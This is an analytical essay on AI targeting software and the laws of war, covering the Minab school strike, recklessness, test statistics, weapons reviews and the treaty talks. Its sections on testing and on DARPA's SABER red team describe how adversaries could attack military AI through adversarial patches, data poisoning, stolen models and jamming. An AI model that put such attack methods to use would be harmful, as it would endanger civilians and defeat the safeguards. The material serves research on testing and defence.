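A soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a crowd is using a lawful weapon indiscriminately. If a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, its normal use is unlawful no matter how careful the commander is.

Targeting software is hard to sort in this way because its errors depend heavily on where an army uses it. The crude ship detector described earlier made one wrong mark in 82 when civilian boats had left the area, but half its marks were wrong when the fishing fleet had stayed. A missile guided by that detector is not indiscriminate by nature, because it can be directed at warships in waters that civilian boats have left. Launching it among fishing boats could well be indiscriminate use if the commander knew they were there.

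In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the lawyer Marta Bo (2025) asks what error rate, such as 50% or 70%, would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no agreement among states. The treaty gives no figure either, and a single figure would be a poor test because the harm depends on what the weapon mistakes for a target. If half of its detections are false, the weapon may only waste missiles in a desert where most of the false detections are rocks, but it may kill many civilians in a town where they are buses.

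Bo adds that a system also has to recognise what it must not attack, and many states acknowledge that training one to recognise wounded or surrendering people is still difficult. There is no human benchmark for these systems, because armies do not publish comparable statistics on their soldiers' errors.

Article 51(4) would prohibit a weapon that could not reliably tell military objectives from civilian objects in any of the settings where its owner meant to use it, whatever anyone intended. Most systems work acceptably in some places and badly in others, so the legal argument is usually about how the weapon was used, and therefore about what the commander knew.

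### An unforeseeable malfunction

A cruise missile that has flown correctly 5,000 times might hit a clinic on its next flight because of a software fault that no test had revealed. This would be a terrible accident, but the attack would not be indiscriminate if the commander had aimed at a military objective with a weapon that could hit it and had no reason to expect the fault.

Bo's article is a reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who uses a similar example in a 2023 defence of autonomous weapons. According to Bo, Heller argues that a soldier who did not suspect that a normally reliable missile would malfunction is not criminally responsible for the deaths. Heller sees no reason to treat the failure of an autonomous weapon differently.

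He is right about an unforeseeable fault, but only for the first failure. If engineers then trace the fault to extreme cold and warn the army, a commander who launches the same type of missile over a town in the same cold has been told of the risk. Many kinds of targeting software failure are also foreseeable, even if nobody can predict which image will cause the next one. Since Maven's trouble with snow in 2022, an army that sends a desert-trained detector into a winter campaign without testing it can hardly claim that its failure was unforeseeable.

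What a commander should have known depends partly on what her institution told her. Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this. The victims were friendly aircrew, so the law on indiscriminate attacks did not apply, but the same could happen to civilians. The operator would then have a good excuse, unlike the people who kept the test results from her.

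### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A mistake is honest if the attacker believed that the target was lawful, and reasonable if a careful commander with the information reasonably available would have believed it too. Whether a mistake must be both to defeat a charge depends on the offence. If a crime requires intent to attack civilians, an honest belief that they were soldiers defeats the charge, even if the belief was unreasonable. Heller's example is a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". If recklessness is enough, an honest belief may not protect a person who formed it by ignoring an obvious risk.

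The online law journal Just Security, in an analysis of the strike on the school in Minab, argues that a wrong classification cannot turn a school into a lawful target, however confident the people who classified it were. That is correct about the status of the building, but it doesn't settle whether the attacker broke the law. The duty to verify requires attackers to do everything *feasible*, and that word would have no purpose if every factual error were a violation.

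The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is more lenient toward the attacker. According to Kumar, it calls for a decision made in good faith based on the information available at the time, and "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions. This standard depends heavily on what counts as "available". An officer may have only a database entry that reads "barracks" on his screen, while anyone with a web browser could find photographs of pupils at the same address. If "available" means only what the software displays, an army could make its mistakes count as reasonable by showing its officers less information.

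### A known error rate

A test shows a commander that one in ten of the people his software marks as fighters is not a fighter. He orders strikes on everyone it marks. Before each strike, he can truthfully say that the target is probably a fighter, but he can't say that all the targets probably are. If the errors are independent, the chance that the first 44 strikes all target fighters is about 1%. He knows that he will kill people who are not fighters, even though he doesn't know which strikes will kill them.

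Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. A commander who has read the targeting system's test report is aware of the risk, so the argument over whether he is reckless is about whether the risk was justifiable.

According to Bo, Heller argues that human soldiers also misidentify targets and usually go unpunished, so autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen this accountability gap. He expects them to narrow it by making fewer mistakes. His defenders could add that every gun and analyst has an error rate, and that an army that could not accept any errors could not fight.

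Bo replies that no one should accept the gap as inevitable, and that armies may use the word "mistake" to hide failures of a whole system. She doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors cleanly, because people choose the training data and the software then shapes what people decide. She quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who would not accept an army's assurance that a system is right 99.9% of the time if the army cannot explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases.

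Michel's demand is too strict if it means that no residual error is tolerable, since no human process would meet it either. But Heller's comparison doesn't excuse errors that the army could easily have prevented. Suppose 10 of 100 marked people are wrongly marked, and a ten-minute check against a separate source would catch eight of those errors. An army that makes the check and still strikes the other two has a serious argument that it took a justifiable risk. If it had time for the check but skipped it, it accepted eight avoidable errors to save time. When a marked man is about to fire a rocket, there may be no time for the check, and the same error rate may be acceptable.

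A known error rate shows awareness of a risk, but not that the risk was unjustifiable. A court would also need to know what further checks were feasible, how much of a burden they would have been and how urgent the strike was.

Bombs also miss at a known rate, but planners can include the likely misses in their estimate of civilian harm. They cannot include a man wrongly marked as a fighter, because they have already counted his death as a military advantage.

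### Is recklessness enough for a war crime?

Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, notes that failing to take all feasible precautions in an attack violates the laws of war but is not automatically a war crime. A war crime also requires a serious violation and a guilty state of mind.

The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its study of customary law that an act is a war crime only if the person commits it wilfully, which it takes to mean intentionally or recklessly. The strongest precedent for including recklessness is the 2003 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces sniped at and shelled Sarajevo. The trial judges held that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". They also required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

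Galić's forces attacked civilians in a besieged city for almost two years. Applying his case to officers who trusted a wrong database entry would stretch it considerably, because they did not have evidence of repeated civilian deaths. The case applies more closely to a commander who keeps striking from a list after learning that many of the names on it are wrong.

The US military reads "willfully" more narrowly. Kumar writes that it generally takes the word to mean that a person knew what he was doing and intended it. After an American aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It concluded that the violations were not war crimes because that label is typically reserved for intentional acts.

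A case based on recklessness would also be hard to bring at the International Criminal Court (ICC), because its statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or launched one knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Bo accepts that such crimes currently require direct intent, but expects courts to move towards asking whether the accused knew of or could have foreseen the risk. She also expects more cases about omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to intervene, because people in targeting systems increasingly act as supervisors.

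That is a forecast, because when Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. The view that recklessness is enough has good support in customary law and in the Yugoslav tribunal's cases, but a prosecutor could not rely on it at the ICC, and even less in an American court martial.

### Failure to verify and the UN finding on Minab

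In the earlier example of a barracks that had become a school, an officer who had no reason to hurry and could have checked a recent image within minutes would have breached the duty to verify by not doing so. Amnesty International UK likewise treats the apparent American reliance on outdated intelligence at Minab as a serious violation of the principle of precaution.

Calling such a strike *indiscriminate* requires a further argument because, unlike random shelling, it hits the building the crew aimed at. On a literal reading of Article 51(4), the strike qualifies because a school is not a military objective, so the attack was not directed at a specific military objective. But this reading would make every honest misidentification an indiscriminate attack. It is more convincing if the attacker had so little current information about the building that he was really firing at a coordinate.

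On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). At Minab, two American missiles had struck the school on 28 February, years after a wall separated it from a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

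"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It is also the test for an ICC arrest warrant, so it can justify opening a case but not convicting a defendant. Fact-finding missions investigate but cannot prosecute, as The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* explains, but national or international courts can use their findings.

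#### The mission's reasoning

The mission first had to establish whose missile it was and whether the school was the target. It relied on press accounts of the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry and on the fact that only the United States used Tomahawk missiles in this war. Таралеж's *Доклад на ООН*, a Bulgarian news report, says survivors described two hits on the building. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or incidental damage from the strikes on the compound next door.

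The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. The United States had neither updated the school's entry in its targeting databases nor confirmed that the building was a military objective. The mission considered this more than negligence because the United States had struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

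The evidence for a failure to verify is strong. Satellite images from 2016 showed that the building was separate from the compound, and the strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Awareness is much harder to establish. An army with thousands of old records surely knows that some of them are wrong, but that does not show that any officer knew this particular record was doubtful. The passage that news agencies quote attributes the awareness to "the US", whereas a criminal court would need to find that a particular person was aware.

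Others have been more cautious. According to Kumar, more than 100 US-based international law experts judged in April that the strike probably violated the laws of war and could be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

The available evidence doesn't answer Kumar's questions about whether anyone prepared a list of protected sites for Minab, whether the school was on it, and whether anyone consulted it before the strike. An officer who ignored a list that included the school would be in far more legal trouble than one who received a target file with no warning in it.

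#### AI and the finding

As the news agencies report it, the mission based its finding on an outdated record and a missing check, not on any use of AI. The finding would be the same if the record had been on paper.

Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who claimed that staff relied too heavily on AI. According to Hindustan Times, these officials said that some personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, which draws on New York Times reporting, describes the language model Claude, which Maven uses, as unlikely to have been the primary cause.

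If the officials are right, the legal effect depends on why staff expected Maven to catch the error. An officer who was taught in training that the software checked the age of every record made a fairly reasonable mistake, and the fault lies with whoever designed the training. If he had been told that it didn't and relied on it anyway, he was much closer to recklessness.

#### The American response

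The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. According to Таралеж, a State Department official said the United States gave the findings no credence. Shalev (2026) writes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission sent three letters to Washington and received no reply.

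President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but the mission accused the United States of recklessness, not of deliberately killing schoolchildren.

### A hacked system

An enemy intruder could change one digit in a target record, causing a missile meant for an ammunition depot to destroy a clinic 111 metres away. The commander's mistake would probably be reasonable if the attacking army had protected its records sensibly and its staff had compared the coordinates with a recent image. The enemy might, for example, have altered the record after the last check.

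Her position is weaker if she knew the system was insecure. If she had read a warning about it like the Army's 2025 memo on the NGC2 prototype, and fired on its coordinates without checking them against another source, she could not claim that tampering was unforeseeable. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions.

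The intruder may be the main culprit. A person who redirects a missile to a clinic to kill the patients is attacking civilians, even if someone else launched it. The ICC statute covers crimes committed through another person, even if that person is innocent. If the intruder only wanted the missile to miss and it fell on a block of flats, his intent is harder to establish. The same problem arises when a defending army spoofs satellite navigation to turn drones away from a base, because the drones may come down on civilians. The defender also has a duty to protect civilians under its control, as far as feasible, from the effects of attacks.

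### From unreliable software to an unlawful attack

Two steps in the argument need little further evidence. An army may not use a weapon that cannot be directed at military objectives in the conditions for which it is intended, and it must still verify targets when its software is unreliable. If anything, it has to check more carefully once it knows about the weakness, because the need for further checks is then more obvious.

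A mistaken strike is not necessarily indiscriminate just because the software behind it often errs. An officer may have checked a bad recommendation thoroughly and still been deceived by the enemy's camouflage. Investigators need to know what the software displayed, what other information was available, how much time there was and whether anyone had raised a doubt. In a criminal case, the prosecution must also prove what the individual accused knew or intended.

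These facts are likely to be spread among several people. A programmer may know the error rate, an analyst may know that the file is old, and a commander may know neither. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who write that a strike can kill civilians while "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". She also warns against the opposite error of blaming the nearest human operator, which has tended to happen in aviation accidents involving automation, even where the automated system had taken over much of the control. Whether programmers or the officials who carry out weapons reviews can be criminally responsible for a strike remains unsettled.

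### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and a claim that it failed to verify a target does not require proof of any one officer's intent. If one agency had a current map and the targeting staff used an old one, each employee might have an excuse, but the state had the current map and failed to use it. A state is likewise responsible for a hack if the hackers belong to its forces or act on its instructions.

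The consequences also differ when a targeting failure is an indiscriminate attack. Kumar writes that a state responsible for violating the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must prosecute war crimes by its own forces. The UN mission called for full compensation for the victims at Minab and Lamerd. After earlier strikes, the United States has made *ex gratia* payments, which are not an admission of wrongdoing and are not meant to meet the international standard.

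The Pentagon's administrative inquiry into Minab can establish what happened and recommend discipline. But Kumar points out that it cannot by itself meet these obligations, and that previous inquiries into American strikes did not consider whether the strikes were war crimes. For the families, the state's responsibility probably matters more than the dispute over recklessness, because compensation need not wait for a prosecutor to prove what any individual knew.

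## Testing, limits on use and international rules

Compensation comes only after people have died. To prevent wrongful strikes, an army has to know beforehand how often its targeting software makes mistakes and what will happen when it does. Tests can provide some of this information, and limits on how soldiers use the software can reduce the harm from some of the errors that tests miss. States have argued for more than a decade about whether to make such limits binding.

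### What a clean test can prove

If testers show a detector 300 civilian buses and it never labels one "missile launcher", its true error rate may still be above zero. A detector that mislabels one bus in 1,000 would get through 300 buses without a mistake about 74% of the time. The testers can only work out how high the error rate could plausibly be.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The testers look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

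(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. US officials reported a pace of more than 2,000 targets in four days in Iran. At that pace, a 1% error rate would mean at least 20 wrong targets over the four days, and a 0.1% rate would mean about two.

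A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need 474 trials instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%. They may prefer to repair the fault and add later trials to the earlier count, but the earlier failure-free trials tested a different version of the software.

A detector that errs on 1% of buses has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without an error. This matters when many products go through the same test. If 20 suppliers submit detectors with that error rate, the chance that at least one passes is nearly two in three, and the army may well buy that one.

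Trials must also measure how often the software marks things that are not targets. Finding 300 launchers out of 300 does not show how often it would mistake a bus for a launcher. In the invented city of one million people, a positive predictive value of 90% required a specificity of about 99.8%. To show that specificity, testers would need to run the software on about 1,500 people known not to be targets, and it would have to mark none of them.

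Small trials provide very little evidence of reliability. In Ukraine's September 2026 test of AI-guided drones, each manufacturer had three attempts. The 3/n shortcut does not work for so few trials, but under the full formula, even three hits out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

A test with many images can contain far fewer independent trials. If a drone films ten vehicles and testers take 30 frames of each, they have 300 images but closer to ten independent trials, because a detector that recognises a vehicle in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. Ten independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 26% on the failure rate.

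### When the bound no longer applies

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 buses stood in snow, the detector has passed only 30 trials in snow, and its error rate there could be as high as 9.5%. If none did, the test gives no bound for snow. Running 300 trials for each combination of four terrains, three kinds of weather and five types of vehicle would take 18,000 trials. Simulation can supply many of them cheaply, but it should not be relied on alone, since the printed patches that worked on screen were less effective outdoors.

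Updates also make earlier test results out of date. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, contrasts military hardware, which armies buy over decades, with AI models, which may need updating within hours. Suppose a weapon needs 3,000 live trials and the range can run 100 a day, so testing takes a month. If the developer updates the model every week, each version gets at most 700 trials, which can at best show a failure rate below about 0.43%.

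Testers can rerun thousands of stored images on each new version within minutes, which catches many of the faults that an update introduces. But if developers keep correcting the model until it passes, they are in effect training it on the test, so some of the images have to stay hidden from them. Sofia and colleagues also propose incremental certification, in which testers approve changes to a system without repeating the whole certification, and hope to see it demonstrated between 2027 and 2029. This is harder for neural networks than for ordinary software, because retraining may alter every weight in a network at once, while a programmer can often trace which functions a changed line of code affects.

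An enemy undermines the test more thoroughly, because the formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will meet. Suppose one pattern in 10,000 makes a detector miss a launcher. Random testing would seldom find it, but an enemy with a copy of the model can try 30,000 patterns on a computer. By the same formula, he has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which he can then put on every launcher he has.

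### DARPA's red team

The closest thing to a realistic test against an enemy who searches for flaws is a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. In March 2025 DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to build a red team for military AI.

In its description of the SABER programme, DARPA lists data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft as risks that researchers have confirmed in theory. But it acknowledges that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

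The red team attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme lasts 24 months and has four main stages, with repeated exercises in battlefield-like settings. Teams develop new attacks on AI, use them against the vehicles and aircraft, and improve them for the next exercise. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks. For example, an enemy might steal a drone's AI model, use the copy to compute a patch that fools the drone, and jam its link so that no operator can correct the mistake.

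DARPA's descriptions of SABER contain no results. The deadline for proposals was 6 May 2025, so the 24-month programme is unlikely to finish before the middle of 2027, and the armed forces would have good reason to keep any flaws it finds secret. SABER's stated scope also leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven.

A red team that breaks into a system proves that the system has a flaw, but a team that fails proves much less. Its failed attempts cannot be used to calculate a 3/n upper bound on the chance of a successful attack, because they are not a random sample of what an enemy might try. How reassuring the result is depends on the team's skill, the time it had and how much it was allowed to attack.

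### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

States use legal reviews to decide what test results mean for a weapon's use in war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol but conducts such reviews under its own policy. States don't have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

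The words "some or all" matter for targeting software because a reviewer could approve the crude ship detector for waters that civilian boats have left but refuse it near a fishing port. To do this, she needs separate error rates for the two places and a rule for deciding which updates require a new review.

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each target. The directive is demanding about failure:

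- Its definition of failure covers software errors and human mistakes, and also jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and tampering in the supply chain.
- Testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing.
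- Designers must include safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the harm an unintended attack or interference by unauthorised people could cause.
- If machine learning or another change alters how the weapon operates, it has to go through testing again.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

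As written, these requirements address nearly every kind of failure described so far, but they have two large gaps. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials can approve a weapon after either 30 or 300 error-free trials. It also covers only weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only recommends targets, even if an officer approves each recommendation in 20 seconds.

#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

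The 2023 text of the directive was still in force in spring 2026, but Congress had tightened its oversight. The Pentagon must now report changes to the directive within 30 days, submit an annual report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver.

The capacity to carry out the tests has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees operational testing across the armed forces, reducing it to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said much of its work was redundant. The army, navy and air force still run their own tests, but the office exists to provide a more independent judgement, because the services also want the weapons they are testing.

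Another small office promotes the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The Pentagon authorised it to hire ten people in 2023, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements didn't match the guidelines. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, a project's staff would have no reliable way to notice that snow, a software update or enemy action had made their test results obsolete.

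The Pentagon has also shortened some reviews. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reposted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a 2026 memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Under the memo, legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk".

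There is a good case for speed, since a base without defences is exposed to attack while it waits for paperwork, and repeating an identical review protects nobody. The memo does not permit anyone to break the law or compromise safety. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a material change. A retrained model may run on the same hardware, with the same radar and missile, yet make different mistakes. If officials treat it as the same configuration, they will rely on tests of a model that is no longer in the weapon.

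### Limits that work when the model is wrong

No realistic test can rule out errors, so it makes sense to limit the damage they can do. Armed forces already do this with missile-defence weapons. ICRC (2016) lists the usual limits as a single task, targets that are mainly objects and vehicles, a restricted area and period of autonomous operation, and a procedure for deactivating the weapon. Civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars similarly set strict requirements for human supervision, predictability, operating limits and a way to switch the machine off or make it fail safely (ICRC, 2019).

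Limiting the area and time that armed drones can search makes an overestimate of their targeting model's reliability much less dangerous. Suppose a group of drones wrongly marks one in every 200 civilian vehicles it sees, and five civilian vehicles an hour come into view in each square kilometre. If the drones search 100 square kilometres for six hours, they see 3,000 civilian vehicles and wrongly mark 15. If they search two square kilometres for half an hour, they see five, and a wrong mark occurs about once in 40 missions. If the true error rate is ten times higher than testers estimated, the long search produces 150 wrong marks, and the short one produces about one every four missions.

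| Limit | Failure it contains | Failure it does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets with a physical property that civilian objects lack | A civilian object that merely looks military | A decoy, or a civilian object with the same property |
| A small area | Errors in places nobody assessed | False position signals, or civilians entering the area |
| A short period | An approval that has gone out of date | Changes within the period |
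| A maximum number of attacks | The same error repeated many times | The first errors |
| A way to abort | An error that someone notices in time | An error nobody can see, or a jammed link |
| A safe state when data are lost | An attack based on missing data | False data that look normal |

A limit on target types helps only if it does not depend on the model that makes the mistakes. An order to attack only missile launchers does not protect a bus that the model labels "launcher". Israel's Harpy is safer in this respect because it homes in on radar signals, which an ordinary bus does not transmit. Civilian ships and airports do transmit them, so its use must also be limited to a suitable area.

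A geographic limit also works only if the weapon can locate itself accurately, and spoofed navigation signals can lead it across the boundary. A time limit is harder to spoof because a timer needs no outside signal.

An abort command needs a working link and an operator who can see something the software missed. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human decisions at earlier stages can't replace control during use, and that such control may require weapons to operate at human speed. This argument fits a search over a town, but it fits less well with defence against a missile that arrives in seconds, where control has to come mainly from tight limits on what the weapon can target and where.

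The safe state is the limit that most reduces an army's effectiveness under jamming. An enemy can defeat a drone by jamming alone if the drone is designed to fly home, land or crash in an empty field when it loses its link, position or camera. In the earlier example of 600 drones that lost their links in the final seconds, terminal guidance produced 420 hits, and a strict rule to abort would have prevented all of them. A rule could allow the drone to continue if the link fails in the last three seconds, when a drone at 100 kilometres an hour is within about 83 metres of a target the pilot has just seen, and require it to abort if the link fails earlier. Commanders could set a longer period at the front line and none above a road that civilians use.

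None of the limits in the table would have saved the school in Minab, because the error was in the target record. A more useful limit for decision-support software would be an expiry date on target records. The software could block a building from being sent for approval unless someone had checked its record against a new image within, say, the past 30 days. This would slow the first days of a campaign, when an army has thousands of old records, but it would work however confident the software or the officer was.

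### Who judges whether a system is ready

Even with tests and limits on use, someone has to decide when a system is good enough. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the language model Claude, fell out over who should make that decision.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive refused to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude, one on mass domestic surveillance and the other on fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

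Amodei said the Pentagon would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use". He said it had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force Anthropic to remove the restrictions. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the Pentagon as refusing to let private suppliers dictate how it uses technology it has bought.

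Both sides had a reasonable point. A developer usually knows more than its customer about how a model fails, and nobody expects an engine maker to certify an engine it considers unsafe. But the armed forces know the conditions of use, answer to elected leaders and carry the legal responsibility. A commander also can't plan around a tool whose maker may decide mid-war that a mission is unsuitable.

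Using a weapon that is too unreliable to direct at military objectives is unlawful, so the Pentagon and Anthropic could both accept the phrase "any lawful use" and still disagree about whether Claude was reliable enough. The Pentagon could reply that Directive 3000.09 already requires it to determine this. Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive but would need Anthropic's agreement to change a contract.

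Amodei was writing about general models such as Claude, so his argument doesn't apply to a Harpy or to the small detector on a Ukrainian drone. His statement gives no error rate for Claude in a weapon, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one either. Both sides in the dispute would have learned more about readiness from a jointly agreed test than from the lawsuits that followed.

#### The court rulings

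On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended these measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled largely for Anthropic, calling the designation "illegal and baseless" and finding that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it, as Mondaq reports.

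A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September about a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

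The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The cases concerned free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of supply-chain risk, so the rulings as reported do not settle whether a language model is reliable enough to select and attack targets.

The majority considers a model that may refuse an order unreliable. A commander who needs a system to act sees a refusal as a failure, just like a crash. But a refusal protects a civilian who would otherwise be hit by mistake. Reliability for the commander can therefore conflict with reliability for the civilian, and a contract that requires only availability favours the commander.

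### The treaty talks in Geneva

An international treaty could take part of this decision away from suppliers and individual armies. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In October 2026, the month before the convention's Review Conference, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for talks on an instrument. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine states that abstained. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

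*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which favours a treaty, follows the drafting of a proposal at talks on AI weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

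The conference therefore gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the path to a binding instrument is "still open; it's not closed". She is right, but Russia and the United States could each still block a protocol, because adopting one would again require consensus.

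ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding agreement. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the three considered the demands for a treaty premature and excessive. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks but the American delegates had looked for an acceptable text.

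Existing law bans indiscriminate attacks, with or without AI, but it sets no required test, maximum error rate or limit on how long a weapon may search, and each state reviews its own weapons in private. Some states argued that existing law is enough, and rules written now might suit the technology of 2026 better than that of 2036. But if rules come later, states will be less willing to give up weapons they have already bought.

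#### Banning unpredictable weapons

The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently "understand, predict or explain" in advance. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for similar bans, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends limits on targets, duration, area and scale, use only where there are no civilians, and supervision by people who can intervene in time.

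The effect of a ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on what users have to predict. If they had to predict what a neural network will do with every possible image, the ban would cover almost every weapon that recognises targets with a trained model, because nobody can reliably do that. If they only had to predict the weapon's *effects*, the limits on its use would also matter. A mediocre ship detector that operates for 20 minutes in an empty stretch of sea has quite predictable effects, while a much better one that searches a city for a week does not. The second reading is more workable, but without an agreed standard of evidence, each state will decide for itself that its weapons are predictable.

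Checking compliance with a treaty would be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that needs human approval before each attack and one that doesn't may differ by a single software setting, as with the Patriot's manual and automatic modes. A treaty could require states to keep tamper-evident logs and share their testing methods, though armed forces would resist showing an enemy where their software fails.

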